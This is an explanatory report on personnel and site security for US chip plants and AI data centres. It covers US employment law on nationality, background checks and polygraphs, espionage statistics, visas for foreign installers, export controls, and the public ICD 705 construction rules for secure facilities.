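A citizens-only rule is still risky. A rejected worker has 180 days to file a charge. If the worker alleges deliberate discrimination and the government does not bring a case within 120 days, the worker can take the complaint directly to the tribunal. A future administration could also return to the old priorities.

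### Birthplace and ancestry

American law distinguishes citizenship from national origin. A US citizen born in Shanghai has the same citizenship as one born in Ohio, and an employer who prefers the Ohioan because of birthplace discriminates by national origin. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids this for most private employers with 15 or more staff, as Proskauer's *EEOC Issues Updated Guidance on National Origin Discrimination* explains. Section 1324b forbids it for employers with four to 14. Both laws protect foreign workers on temporary visas as well as Americans.

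The Supreme Court held in 1973 that Title VII allows employers to require citizenship unless the requirement's purpose or effect is to discriminate by national origin. A company that dropped its citizenship rule for Canadians but kept it for Chinese applicants would likely violate Title VII.

Title VII has a national-security exception, which the Code of Federal Regulations (2014) restates. It applies when a federal security programme, under a statute or executive order, sets a requirement for access to a job or its premises and the applicant hasn't met it. The nuclear regulator's access rule could count as such a requirement, but a campus owner's own security policy would not.

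Many companies believed for decades that this exception, or a separate one for genuine job qualifications, let them hire only Americans for export-controlled work. The Justice Department has rejected both arguments, according to JD Supra's *Export Control HR Pitfalls to Avoid*. The EEOC (2025), the federal agency that enforces Title VII, lists customer preference among the reasons that do not justify national-origin discrimination. An AI company's request therefore doesn't justify its landlord in keeping certain nationalities off the site.

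### Background reports

When an employer buys a background report from an outside firm, the Fair Credit Reporting Act requires it to first tell the worker in a separate document and get written permission. Before rejecting someone because of the report, the employer must give them a copy and a summary of their rights so that they can point out mistakes. Search firms sometimes confuse people with similar names.

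Background check reports generally leave out arrests more than seven years old that did not lead to a conviction, unless the job pays $75,000 or more. Federal law puts no time limit on reporting convictions, though some states do. Many states and cities also bar employers from asking about a criminal record until late in the hiring process. Federal contractors must usually wait until they have made a conditional offer, but jobs with access to classified information are exempt.

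If a blanket ban on hiring people with convictions excludes one racial or national group much more than others, the employer may have to show that the ban serves a real need of the job. The EEOC has told employers to consider how serious the offence was, how long ago it happened and what the job involves. Federal agencies largely stopped pursuing such claims in 2025, but workers can still sue. For a job around copper cables, an owner could probably defend rejecting someone recently convicted of stealing metal more easily than rejecting someone with a 20-year-old drunk-driving conviction.

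The Netherlands, home of ASML, does this differently. EU data-protection law lets private companies handle criminal-record data only where EU or national law authorises it. Dutch applicants therefore ask a government agency, Justis, for a certificate of conduct. The agency compares their record with the risks of the job and issues or refuses the certificate. The employer learns the result without seeing the record. This protects applicants' privacy and spares small subcontractors from interpreting criminal records. But the owner of a chip plant has to trust the agency's judgment of what is relevant, and the certificate doesn't show whether an applicant has ties to a foreign intelligence service.

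### Polygraphs

The Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 bars most private employers from requiring or even suggesting a lie-detector test. It does not apply to government agencies, and it lets some of them test contractors' staff for counterintelligence purposes. A builder on an intelligence project may therefore have to take a polygraph test that the owner of a private campus could not require.

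A private employer may ask for a polygraph test while it investigates a particular loss, such as one caused by industrial espionage or sabotage. The employer must reasonably suspect the worker, who must have had access to the property, and must give at least 48 hours' written notice. It can't dismiss the worker on the test result alone. Another exception lets certain security firms test applicants for jobs guarding important facilities or proprietary information. A guard company at an AI data centre might qualify even though the data centre itself would not. The general ban probably does owners little harm, since even a good polygraph flags far more innocent people than spies.

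### Nationality as a sign of risk

Some security specialists think these limits are dangerously naive about China. A 2017 Chinese law obliges citizens and organisations to support the state's intelligence work, which adds to the worry that employees could be pressured through relatives in China. The AI industry is heavily exposed to that pressure. The think tank MacroPolo studied authors at a leading AI conference in 2022 and found that 38 per cent of the top researchers at American institutions had taken their first degree in China, compared with 37 per cent in the United States. A citizens-only rule would have excluded Linwei Ding, the former Google engineer, who is a Chinese national.

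The broadest count also gives this side some support. Alex Nowrasteh of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that favours immigration, identified 1,485 people who committed espionage or related crimes in the United States from 1990 to 2019, of whom 890 were born abroad and 583 in the United States. He put the yearly chance of being an identified spy at about one in 2.2 million for people born abroad and one in 13.1 million for people born in the country. The first rate is about six times the second, though part of the gap may reflect where investigators looked.

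Both risks are tiny, however. Suppose that a quarter of a site's 8,000 builders were born abroad. At Nowrasteh's rates, those 2,000 people would include one identified spy about every 1,100 years, and the other 6,000 one about every 2,200 years. An AI campus attracts more spies than an ordinary workplace, so the true risks must be higher, but nobody knows by how much. Excluding the 2,000 would remove about two-thirds of the expected cases if spies were split between the two groups as in the past, but an intelligence service that knew the rule would send someone born in the United States.

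The Justice Department's China Initiative is the main evidence on the effects of concentrating on one country. The department started it in November 2018 to pursue economic espionage and later charged many academics with hiding their ties to China. MIT Technology Review counted 77 cases in December 2021. Only 19 included a charge under the Economic Espionage Act. Almost 90 per cent of the defendants were of Chinese heritage, and about a quarter of all defendants had been convicted.

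Several of the academic cases failed. A judge acquitted Anming Hu, an engineer at the University of Tennessee, in September 2021. Prosecutors dropped charges against Gang Chen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology four months later. An appeals court overturned the only remaining conviction of Feng Tao, a chemist at the University of Kansas, in 2024. The department ended the initiative in February 2022. Matthew Olsen, who led the review, said the label had contributed to a perception that the department treated people with ties to China differently, but he did not conclude that bias had driven the prosecutions.

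Defenders of the initiative answer that the conviction rate is misleading, because some defendants were in China, beyond the reach of American courts, and other cases were still open. They can also point to successful prosecutions. Yanjun Xu, a Chinese intelligence officer who tried to steal aircraft-engine technology, received 20 years in prison in 2022. Xiaoqing Zheng, an engineer at General Electric, received two years for stealing turbine secrets. But a citizens-only hiring rule would have stopped neither man, because Xu worked from China and Zheng was a US citizen.

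Critics also point to the researchers the United States loses. In a survey of about 1,300 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities, which Yu Xie and colleagues published in 2023, 72 per cent said they did not feel safe as academic researchers and 61 per cent had thought about leaving the country. The respondents chose to take part, and those who thought about leaving may not go. Still, if more than a third of top AI researchers in America studied in China first, China would benefit even if only a modest number left, although the policy was meant to hold it back.

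Citizens spy too. Aldrich Ames of the CIA and Robert Hanssen of the FBI, among the most damaging spies in American history, were born in the United States and held high clearances. Identity documents can also mislead an employer. According to Data Privacy + Security Insider, the Justice Department announced in April 2026 that two US nationals had been sentenced to 108 and 92 months in prison for helping North Korean IT workers get jobs. The scheme misused more than 80 American identities. An employer who insisted on citizens might have felt safer hiring those workers because they appeared to be American.

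Nationality carries some information about risk, but too little to justify excluding people, and an adversary can easily get around a ban. Private employers do better to ask everyone with sensitive access about their conduct, including outside jobs, companies they own and payments from foreign governments, and to dismiss those who lie. Ding, for example, had not told Google about the Chinese start-up. These questions would miss someone who is under pressure but has nothing to declare, so limits on access would have to cover that case.

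### What an employer may require

The table applies to a private employer in the United States. State law may be stricter.

| Requirement | When the employer may impose it | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of identity and permission to work | For everyone | Workers choose which documents to show from the official list |
| Criminal-record and job-history checks | For everyone | Notice and written consent for a bought report, and a copy before any rejection |
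| Questions about outside jobs and foreign government pay | For everyone | The same questions for everyone in the same kind of job |
| Proof of US-person status | For jobs that involve export-controlled items | Separate from the check on permission to work |
| Polygraph test | In an investigation of a specific loss, or for some security firms' applicants | Written notice, and no dismissal on the result alone |
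| US citizenship | Only where a law, regulation, executive order or government contract requires it | Only for the jobs that the requirement covers |
| Security clearance | Only for government work that needs one | The government decides |
| A foreign passport from a permanent resident, as a condition of work | Never | None |
| A particular birthplace or ancestry, as the employer's own security rule | Never | None |

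## Bringing in foreign specialists

A new chip plant needs some specialists who can't be hired locally. Most engineers who have started up a leading-edge plant live in Taiwan or South Korea, and the people who know certain machines best work for suppliers in Japan and the Netherlands. Owners fly these specialists in for anything from a few weeks to years. Owners have to fit them into visa categories meant for business visitors and comply with export controls that may forbid a colleague from showing them a process instruction.

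### Why a new plant imports people

Written instructions contain only part of what a chipmaker knows. Machines behave slightly differently in a new building, so engineers have to adjust the recipe. People who did this at the previous plant do it faster. TSMC has done it mostly in Taiwan, and the South Korean memory-chip makers Samsung and SK Hynix have done it mostly at home.

Three of the largest makers of chip machinery, Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, are American. But a leading-edge plant also needs printing machines from ASML of the Netherlands, and Tokyo Electron of Japan sells most of the machines that coat wafers with light-sensitive chemicals. The maker's own staff normally install such equipment, and ASML's newest model reportedly takes about 250 engineers six months to assemble. Pipefitters and electricians then connect each machine to gas, water, exhaust and power, which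 local unions regard as their work.

### TSMC in Arizona

In July 2023 TSMC's chairman, Mark Liu, told analysts that Arizona had too few workers with the skills to build a chip plant, and the company delayed the start of production from late 2024 to 2025. *TSMC complains it can't find enough skilled workers* (Gordon, 2023) repeats a Nikkei Asia report that the company was also negotiating with the US government over faster visas for about 500 Taiwanese engineers. TSMC said the visitors would stay for a limited time and would not affect the 12,000 people already on site each day.

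The building unions were angry. Aaron Butler, who led the Arizona Building and Construction Trades Council, answered that Arizona workers had built Intel's chip plants for 40 years and that the unions had supplied all the labour TSMC asked for. He also complained that the company never named the skills local workers lacked, according to Tom's Hardware's *AZ Union Fires Back at TSMC's 'Offensive' Claims of Unskilled U.S. Workers*. He suspected that TSMC wanted cheaper labour, Construction Dive (2023) reported. A pipefitters' union and two political groups urged residents to ask Congress to block the visas, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC Faces Opposition to 500 Taiwanese Worker Visas for Arizona Fab*.

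Both sides may have been partly right. Arizona's crews knew how to build a chip plant, but they had learned on Intel's designs, and TSMC wanted people who knew its own. Gordon notes that demand for chips was weak at the time, which may have given TSMC another reason to go slowly.

The two sides settled in December 2023. Under GPEC's *TSMC Arizona, AZBTC agree to workforce partnership* (2023), TSMC would help to develop union training and share its safety audits and incident records. A joint committee would meet every quarter and forecast once a year how many workers the site would need. TSMC said it would focus on hiring locally, but both sides accepted that it or its suppliers may need foreign workers with "specialized experience". The agreement doesn't limit their number or define the experience, so TSMC kept most of its freedom to bring them in. The annual forecast may be the most useful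 part for security, because it would give the owner months of warning about how many people it will need to check.

In January 2024 TSMC delayed its second Arizona plant from 2026 to 2027 or 2028, again partly because of a shortage of skilled workers, according to Construction Dive. Yet the first plant began volume production in late 2024, as originally planned. The Taiwanese engineers may have put it back on schedule, or the warning of a delay may have been too pessimistic, but public evidence doesn't show which.

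Deborah Howington, a recruiting manager at TSMC's office in San Jose, California, sued the company in August 2024, and twelve others had joined by November. They alleged that TSMC discriminated against people who were not East Asian in hiring, promotion and dismissal, and pointed out that most of its 2,668 North American workers at the end of 2023 came from Taiwan and China. According to Taipei Times (2025), Howington's lawyer asked the court in April 2025 to add 15 plaintiffs from Arizona, and TSMC's lawyer objected that they didn't belong in a California case.

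By December 2026 the same lawyer represented 27 current and former employees in two class actions, according to ABC Color's *Trump impulsa en Arizona una planta taiwanesa de chips* (2026). The plaintiffs allege that TSMC arranged to hire Taiwanese workers for Arizona before advertising the jobs there. TSMC denies choosing staff by race, nationality or sex. HRD's *TSMC faces class action alleging systemic gender discrimination across US* (2026) describes a separate class action that accuses the company of discriminating against women.

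An employer that brings in a foreign engineer on a visa must still comply with the discrimination law that protects other workers. It can more easily defend a temporary transfer for a specific task than a habit of filling senior posts from headquarters.

TSMC employs more than 3,500 people in Arizona, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Marks TSMC's Fifth Arizona Expansion Phase* (2026). It broke ground on the fifth phase on 4 December 2026. The first plant now contributes to profits, according to Chen's *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (2026), and the second is receiving its machines and should start volume production in the third quarter of 2027. The third should start receiving machines in September 2027. TSMC will therefore need foreign installers repeatedly for years.

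### The raid on a Georgia battery plant

On 4 September 2025 federal immigration agents raided a site in Ellabell, Georgia, where Hyundai and LG Energy Solution were building a battery plant. They detained 475 people, 317 of them South Korean. It was the largest single-site operation in the history of Homeland Security Investigations, which led the raid. The plant was to make car batteries, but its owners staffed it much as a foreign chipmaker would, with specialists on short trips to install machines and start production.

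Of the detained Koreans, 170 had entered under ESTA, the online approval that lets citizens of friendly countries visit without a visa. Another 146 held B-1 business or B-2 tourist visas, and one had a valid work permit, according to The Korea Daily's *Samsung, SK hynix cut ESTA trips to U.S. after mass detentions*. LG Energy Solution employed 47 of them, according to Asia News Network's *Visa clash overshadows Korean role in building American factories, creating new jobs* (2025). Hyundai said none were its own employees. Most had come through partner companies.

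About a week later, 316 of them flew home on a chartered plane. South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs said the flight also carried 14 non-Korean employees of Korean companies, including ten Chinese citizens. An American customer that hires a Korean firm may therefore receive technicians from a third country, and should ask for names and nationalities before they travel.

The search warrant named four people, none of them among the detained Koreans (Han, 2026, *Over 300 Korean workers take legal action against US gov't*). A year after the raid, prosecutors had charged nobody. The Korea Times' *LG, Hyundai distance themselves from workers' legal actions over Georgia raid* (2026) adds that the authorities had not publicly explained what became of the case. More than 300 of the workers have begun filing claims against nine federal agencies, which they must do before they can sue. They say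 agents shackled them, gave them no interpreters and made them sign documents they couldn't understand (CBS News, 2026, *South Korean workers detained in Georgia Hyundai plant raid file claims*).

Christopher Landau, the US deputy secretary of state, promised in Seoul that the workers would face no disadvantage if they returned, Fortune (2025) reported. In Washington on 30 September 2025, the two governments agreed to open a desk for Korean investors at the US embassy in Seoul and to set up direct contacts between Korean diplomats and the immigration agencies. American officials also confirmed that visitors on B-1 visas or ESTA may install, service and repair equipment that a company has bought abroad, according to The Korea Times' *US pledges to install Seoul desk to address visa issues* (2025). The State Department put this in a fact sheet a few days later. It told the Embassy of Japan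 in the United States that the guidance applies to every nationality, so it also covers Dutch and Taiwanese installers.

The larger Korean request was for a new visa for technicians on short assignments. Kang (2026) reported in *Georgia Hyundai ICE Raid* that the visa did not exist a year later. Companies had sent fewer people from Korea and hired more locally, but still couldn't find enough workers with the right experience. Some of the detained workers have returned to American battery plants on the same B-1 visas they held during the raid, which makes it hard to believe that those visas were clearly the wrong ones.

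### Visa routes for installers

The State Department's manual for visa officers, in a passage that Open Casebook reproduces, sets narrow conditions for visiting installers. The contract of sale must specifically require the foreign seller to provide the service. The visitor must have unique knowledge that the seller needs to fulfil the contract, and must receive no pay from an American source. The rule doesn't cover building or construction work, except for supervising or training others who do it.

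Suppose ASML sells a machine to a plant in Arizona. A Dutch engineer who comes to assemble and align it should qualify for a B-1 visa if the sales contract includes installation. A Dutch pipefitter who connects its cooling water may not, because that looks like construction. The same pipefitter could probably come to supervise an Arizona crew that does the connecting. On a busy site, one person might do all three jobs in a morning, and an immigration agent who walked in would have trouble telling which one they were doing.

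The rule was also a poor fit for process engineers, who come to teach a method and may have no machine to install. On 4 December 2025 the State Department added a category for "specialized trainers". According to Clark Hill's *Department of State to Add “Specialized Trainers”* (2025), these trainers must teach American workers to use equipment or processes from a foreign company, in support of a project such as starting up a plant. They must have knowledge not widely available in the United States. As with other B-1 visitors, they may stay for up to six months and no American employer may pay them.

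| Route | Who it suits | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| ESTA | Installers from Taiwan, South Korea, Japan, the Netherlands and other visa-waiver countries | 90 days a visit, with the same activities as a B-1 |
| B-1 visa | Installers under a sales contract, and specialised trainers | Six months, no US pay, no ordinary construction work |
| E-2 visa | Managers and essential specialists of a company from a treaty country that has invested in the US | Must share the company's nationality, and preparation can take too long for a short job |
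| L-1 visa | Managers and specialists moving within one corporate group | A year's earlier work for the group abroad, and strict limits on lending specialists to another company |
| H-1B visa | Engineers in jobs that need a degree | An annual cap on new workers for most employers, and selection that favours higher pay |
| H-2B visa | Tradespeople for a temporary need | An annual cap, and the employer must first look for American workers |

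The short-term routes have low fees. The ESTA fee rose to $40 in September 2025. The State Department set the application fee at $185 for a B-1 and $315 for an E-2 in June 2023, and in July 2025 Congress ordered an additional fee of at least $250 for most temporary visas. E-2 and L-1 applications also take legal work, which matters more than the fee when a machine needs a specialist urgently.

The cost of an H-1B visa is hard to predict. An employer normally pays $2,000 to $5,000, according to Financial Express' *Huge relief for Indian H-1B workers* (2026). In September 2025 President Trump imposed a $100,000 payment, mainly for workers coming from abroad, and a year later he extended it to September 2027. Two federal courts have blocked it, the second on 30 September 2026. The government intends to collect the money if the applicable order is lifted, according to The National Law Review's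 *Federal Court Issues New Order Blocking Agency Implementation of $100,000 H-1B Fee* (2026). A separate proposal would charge $103,265 for many new petitions. If either charge took effect, bringing in 500 engineers on H-1B visas would cost at least $50 million. TSMC said it would use E-2 visas for its Taiwanese specialists, so neither charge would have applied to them.

All of these routes include screening, but the owner still has to vet the workers. An ESTA applicant fills in an online form and normally doesn't meet a consular officer. The government checks the answers against its databases, but doesn't ask the applicant's last three employers about theft. The owner has to make those checks, with help from the company that sends the worker.

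### What the subsidies require

The CHIPS Act of 2022 set aside money for American chip plants, and TSMC finalised an award of up to $6.6 billion in grants and $5 billion in loans in November 2024. The condition most relevant to foreign specialists is that contractors on subsidised construction must pay at least the "prevailing wage", the rate that the Labor Department finds workers in the same trade usually earn locally. Contractors can't avoid the rule by bringing in cheaper workers from abroad. If the rule works, it removes much of the motive that Butler suspected, though the department still has to check payslips from companies whose offices may be in Taiwan.

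Applicants also had to submit workforce plans, and those seeking more than $150 million had to say how they would provide childcare for plant and construction workers. The Commerce Department encouraged agreements with building unions but did not require them. Gordon reported in 2023 that TSMC was uneasy about some of the conditions, including sharing profits with the government.

Other conditions concern China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, which the law calls countries of concern. For ten years a recipient may not substantially expand advanced chipmaking there. The 2023 rules define a substantial expansion as adding more than 5 per cent to a plant's capacity, but allow more room for older types of chip. A recipient also may not knowingly do joint research with, or license sensitive technology to, companies and other bodies that those governments control. The Commerce Department can take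 back the whole award if a company breaks these promises. These restrictions cover what the company does abroad and with whom it shares technology, and do not ban Chinese citizens from working in an American plant. Export controls matter more for those workers.

TSMC's award covered its first three Arizona plants. Later plants can claim a federal tax credit for chip investment, which has its own limits on expansion in countries of concern but no prevailing-wage condition. Unless another contract or state rule requires prevailing wages, the wage protection may therefore apply only to the first three plants.

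### When teaching counts as exporting

American law can treat showing technology to a foreign employee as an export, so a visa doesn't settle what an engineer may learn at work. A "deemed export" happens when somebody releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States. The release can be a conversation, or it can be letting the person read a document or inspect equipment closely enough to learn the technology from it. Walking past a machine in a cleanroom normally doesn't reveal controlled technology, but reading a maintenance manual with process settings might.

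The Bureau of Industry and Security goes by a foreign specialist's most recent citizenship or permanent residency, so it treats an engineer born in China who later became a Canadian citizen as Canadian. The employer then checks whether sending the technology involved to Canada would need a licence. The rule doesn't cover information that anyone can find in published books, or releases to US persons, such as green-card holders.

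US export controls also cover foreign technology once it is in the United States. If TSMC brings a recipe from Taiwan to its Phoenix plant, it may need a licence to show it to a Chinese employee there. The rules are lighter for many releases to citizens of friendly countries, but they vary by technology, so the plant has to keep track of both the documents and the people who open them.

An ordinary login can become an illegal export if it gives a foreign employee unlicensed access to controlled technology. Intevac, a Californian maker of equipment for producing hard disks, agreed in 2014 to pay $115,000, a minor sum for a chipmaker, over allegations that it had let a Russian employee see controlled drawings without a licence. A specialist who arrives for six weeks is especially likely to be given a copy of somebody else's access rights.

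### How Taiwan and South Korea guard their engineers

Taiwan and South Korea, by contrast, worry about their chip engineers leaving, because they could take the know-how behind each country's most valuable industry abroad. In 2022 Taiwan made it a national-security crime to steal "core key technologies" for a foreign power. Its first list of these, in December 2023, included chip production at 14 nanometres and below. (These numbers now name generations of technology, and smaller numbers are newer.) People who work on core technologies with government funding above a set level need permission to travel to China, and those who go without it risk a fine of up to NT$10 million, or about $300,000.

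Taiwan first used the 2022 provisions in a case about TSMC's 2-nanometre process, which was then about to enter mass production. TSMC noticed unusual access to its files and reported it. In August 2025 prosecutors charged three people. One, Chen Li-ming, had left TSMC for the Taiwanese subsidiary of Tokyo Electron, and the other two had worked as TSMC engineers. According to the prosecutors, Chen got former colleagues to provide confidential files so that Tokyo Electron could improve its etching machines and win more of TSMC's orders. The prosecutors asked for prison terms of 14, nine and seven years. In December 2025 they also charged the subsidiary with failing to prevent the theft and sought a fine of NT$120 million. Tokyo Electron had already dismissed an employee and said it had found no evidence that the information had reached outsiders.

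The alleged beneficiary was a trusted supplier from a friendly country, and its staff had good reason to be in touch with TSMC's engineers. A log of who opened which files flagged people involved, which a nationality check aimed at China would not have done.

South Korea keeps a list of "national core technologies". Depending on who paid for the research, companies must either get government approval or notify the government before exporting one. Since July 2025, anyone who leaks such a technology abroad has faced at least three years in prison and a fine of up to 6.5 billion won (more than $4 million). Another law lets companies sign agreements with designated specialists that restrict them from moving to foreign competitors. In February 2025, a Seoul court sentenced a former Samsung manager to seven years in prison for passing memory-chip technology to CXMT, a Chinese rival.

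These laws still matter when an engineer flies to the United States. To get the specialised-trainer visa, applicants have to show that they will pass on specialised or proprietary know-how, but their home government may restrict that same know-how. TSMC and Samsung can get permission for what they teach in their own American plants. A small supplier that sends two technicians may not realise it needs permission.

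### AI data centres are short of electricians

AI data centres need much less foreign knowledge than chip plants. Their builders repeat a fairly standard design, and the workers in short supply are electricians, pipefitters and others who can install power and cooling quickly. A specialist from a transformer maker in South Korea or Germany may visit for a few weeks, but most of the thousands of workers at a site such as Abilene need no knowledge that exists only abroad.

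In a survey published in August 2025 by the Associated General Contractors of America, a trade body, 92 per cent of construction firms said they had trouble filling jobs. Labour shortages had delayed projects at 45 per cent of firms, and 28 per cent said that immigration enforcement had affected them in the previous six months. Contractors have an interest in reporting shortages, because doing so supports their requests for more visas and training money, but the figure for delays is harder to dismiss. The survey covered construction in general. Data centres can outbid most other projects for electricians, so shortages may affect them less than schools or hospitals.

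US visa rules make it hard for data-centre owners to bring in foreign construction workers. The B-1 visa excludes ordinary construction, the H-1B requires a degree, and the H-2B has a basic limit of 66,000 visas a year, shared among all seasonal and temporary businesses, including hotels and landscapers. An owner who needs 500 electricians next month has to take them from other American projects.

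When a contractor has fewer applicants than jobs, rejecting someone over an unexplained gap in employment delays the work. A supervisor will then be tempted to let people start before their checks come back. It is safer to give those people jobs outside the sensitive rooms until the results arrive.

### Weighing delay against risk

Delays to a chip plant are expensive. TSMC's plan for three Arizona plants cost $65 billion, or about $22 billion each. At an 8 per cent annual cost of capital, a finished plant that stands idle loses about $1.7 billion a year, or nearly $5 million a day. The loss is smaller early in construction, before the owner has spent most of the money. Checking 500 visiting engineers at $10,000 each would cost $5 million. On those assumptions, thorough checks pay for themselves if they prevent a single day's stoppage or one theft, and don't hold up the installers by more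 than a day.

The second condition is the harder one to meet. A three-week background check causes little delay if it begins a month before the specialist's flight, but a long one if it begins at the gate. TSMC already knows roughly when its third plant will receive machines, so it can ask each supplier for names well ahead and settle the visas and export licences at the same time. Machines break down without notice, so for emergencies an owner could keep a list of repair engineers it has already checked, and renew the checks each year.

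A ban on foreign specialists would probably delay a new chip plant and make it less secure, because people would be installing unfamiliar machines without the experts who would recognise a fault or a suspicious change. Foreign specialists do carry some risk, and the owner knows less about a technician from a subcontractor's subcontractor than about an engineer who has spent ten years at TSMC. The owner can limit the technician's access to one machine for the dates of the job and have a local engineer escort them and learn the work, which may make the next foreign visit unnecessary.

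## Guarding the building site and its materials

Even a carefully vetted crew can include someone who hides a device in a wall, so the owner also has to control the site and everything that enters it. The fullest public model is ICD 705, the US intelligence directive on sensitive compartmented information facilities (SCIFs), which are rooms or buildings approved for the most closely held American intelligence. *Modernizing the Secure Area* (Fisher 2026) counts more than ten thousand secure areas of various kinds at American companies, most of which look like ordinary offices with heavy doors, unusual locks and no phones.

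### Where ICD 705 applies

Intelligence Community Directive 705 covers facilities that an intelligence agency has formally approved for handling sensitive compartmented information, according to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *ICD 705 SCIFs*. A company can't opt in, because an agency's accrediting official has to sponsor the project at the start of planning. A private AI campus with no intelligence customer therefore falls outside the directive, but the documents are public and any owner can follow them.

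The binding requirements are in the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Physical and Technical Security Standards for Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2010). The National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Technical Specifications for Construction and Management of Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2021) gives the details, down to the spacing of the screws in the walls. The 2021 update, version 1.5.1, only added a chapter about officers from close allies, so the construction rules date from 2020 or earlier.

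The 2021 specifications still applied in mid-2026, although a revision was on the way. In January 2025 the intelligence director's office stopped agencies from reapproving old rooms under old standards. According to *Concept to Clearance* (Brown, Ramirez and Bonham, 2026), a briefing for engineers, the office wanted a list of the necessary upgrades by the end of 2025 and the work finished by the end of 2028. On 4 May 2026 the counterintelligence center withdrew the requirement for upgrade plans. Cushman & Wakefield's *ICD 705 POA&M Rescission* (2026) tells contractors that version 1.5.1 still applies, that the new version may cover rooms already in use, and that deadlines now depend on each agency and programme. Cushman & Wakefield, a property firm, has an interest in persuading clients not to wait, but its advice seems sound. A company that builds a SCIF now may have to alter it within a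 few years.

### The plan and the site security manager

The most useful rule in ICD 705 may be that the accrediting official must approve the site security manager's construction security plan before the agency awards the building contract. Brown and colleagues list the steps in order: a risk assessment, a first draft of the plan, checklists on the site and on stray electronic signals, approval of the concept, and only then a request for bids. Bidders can then include the guards, searches and secure storage in their prices. A builder who learns about them after signing will ask for more money and time, and the agency will be tempted to give way.

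The plan covers the neighbours, the workers, the control of drawings, and how the project will buy, ship and store its materials. Nobody may send or post drawings identified as showing a SCIF on unprotected systems unless the drawings are encrypted. Brown and colleagues also advise designers to tell contractors to "build to the drawings" rather than simply "build to ICD 705", so that a drywall firm, for example, does not have to interpret an intelligence standard.

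A single site security manager is responsible for all security on the project. On a small job, this can be an extra duty for someone already there. The manager inspects the site periodically and must report any breach of the plan to the accrediting official within three business days. Abroad, the manager must also have access to the site at any hour, unless the plan provides an alternative. The manager keeps a list of everyone who worked on the project, which stays in the facility's permanent file. Investigators could use it to identify possible suspects if someone found a transmitter years later.

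### Workers, guards and watchers

The rules are much less strict inside the United States than abroad. The overseas columns below cover sites outside embassy compounds. Embassies must also follow the State Department's standards, and the stricter rule applies where the two conflict.

| | Inside the United States | Abroad, low or medium technical threat (Category III) | Abroad, high or critical technical threat (Categories I and II) |
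|---|---|---|---|
| Who may build | US companies, preferably using citizens | US firms and citizens, with exceptions on military sites | The same |
| Clearance for finish work | No general rule | Secret | Top Secret |
| Guards | If the threat warrants them | Always | Always |
| Trained watchers over uncleared workers | Not required | From the start of the SCIF or its main utilities | Also from the start of neighbouring public or office areas |
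| Share of general building stock that staff may pick without inspecting each item | No limit | 35 per cent | 25 per cent |

Category I and Category II differ by country and also by building, since Category I buildings are more vulnerable to technical attack. The threat ratings come from a classified State Department list, so a contractor can't look them up.

The 2010 standard requires SCIFs in the United States to be built by American companies using "US persons", who need not be citizens. The 2021 specifications add that the workers should be citizens, to reduce risk. If a company uses non-citizens, the accrediting official must ensure that safeguards are in place and recorded in the plan. The word "should" may be too weak to count as the government requirement that a citizens-only hiring rule needs, so a contractor that wants a citizens-only crew would be wise to get that condition written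 into its contract.

Abroad, the rules bar workers from countries that the State Department rates a critical technical threat or lists as prohibited. They also reserve finish work (closing up the walls, taping and sealing the wallboard, fitting trim and painting) for Americans with clearances. An inspector can look inside a wall until it is closed, and whoever closes it is the last person to see what is there. The rule therefore requires scarce cleared workers only at the stage where they make the most difference.

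Uncleared workers abroad give the site security manager their name, address, date and place of birth, proof of citizenship and, where local law allows, fingerprints. If the accrediting official permits foreign workers, the manager has local, national and host-country files checked for criminal or subversive activity, as well as CIA records. Every worker gets a badge and a security briefing. The manager must report any departure from the project in unusual circumstances so that counterintelligence staff can look into it.

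Two kinds of American staff supervise these workers. Cleared American guards control the gates, screen uncleared people and vehicles, and inspect the site at random for forbidden items. Local guards may do the searching, but only under a cleared American's supervision. Construction surveillance technicians hold Top Secret clearances and are trained in both surveillance and the building trades, so they should notice when an electrician does something unusual for the trade. They watch workers install the main utilities and fill the trenches. A project that uses only Top Secret-cleared builders doesn't need the technicians.

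Inside the United States, by contrast, a site must control access, but the other measures are optional. Under the specifications, the plan "may" include identity checks, random searches, signs listing forbidden items, barriers and vehicle inspections. Entrance security at two American SCIF sites could therefore differ greatly, depending on their accrediting officials.

### Buying, moving and storing materials

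The detailed rules on materials apply only to SCIFs outside the United States. They divide materials into those the site can inspect and those it can't. Even a door closer may count as uninspectable if the site has no approved way to examine it.

Staff can freely buy inspectable materials from American suppliers. Anything bought abroad or shipped without protection must pass inspection and then go into secure storage. The rule for American suppliers doesn't cover where they got the goods. This gap probably mattered less when the main worry was a foreign factory next to an American embassy, but a US distributor today may sell equipment made in China.

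Materials that can't be inspected normally come from American suppliers and travel under guard. When staff have to buy them locally, they choose at random among the available suppliers, typically three or more. They buy off the shelf without warning and don't reveal what the materials are for. The specifications also advise against returning to the same shops, because a hostile intelligence service could notice the pattern and tamper with the stock beforehand.

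A courier or escort must keep a guarded shipment in custody or in sight for the whole journey. If the escort loses both, even briefly, the shipment counts as compromised and can't be used in the SCIF. A container can travel unescorted if it has technical safeguards that show tampering, but staff must reject any goods inside that can't be inspected if they find signs of tampering or if the container strays unacceptably from its approved route. American military transport is the first choice, then American carriers, then foreign ones.

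On arrival, materials go into a secure storage area, which can be a solid room with a strong door and an approved lock, or a locked, alarmed and monitored shipping container inside a secure perimeter. Americans with at least a Secret clearance control the area until the builders need the materials. Without secure storage, someone could swap a safe panel for a doctored one overnight, which would largely defeat the earlier precautions.

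### What random selection can stop

A cheaper method is allowed for ordinary building materials. When a shipment arrives for the whole building, cleared US citizens may select part of it at random for the SCIF and take it straight to secure storage. They may select up to 35 per cent in Category III countries and up to 25 per cent in Category I and II countries. They may exceed these limits only if they can inspect each item.

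Suppose a site in a high-threat country receives 1,000 identical wall panels. Cleared staff pick 250 at random for the SCIF, and the rest go into ordinary offices. If a hostile intelligence service has doctored one panel, there is a 25 per cent chance that it ends up in the SCIF. If the service has doctored ten, the chance that at least one ends up there is about 94 per cent.

| Doctored panels among the 1,000 | Chance that none is used if staff pick 250 | Chance that none is used if staff pick 350 |
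|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 65% |
| 5 | 24% | 12% |
| 10 | 6% | 1% |
| 50 | Practically zero | Practically zero |

Random selection therefore does little against a service that can tamper with many panels. If a factory has doctored the whole batch, all 250 panels that staff choose will be bad.

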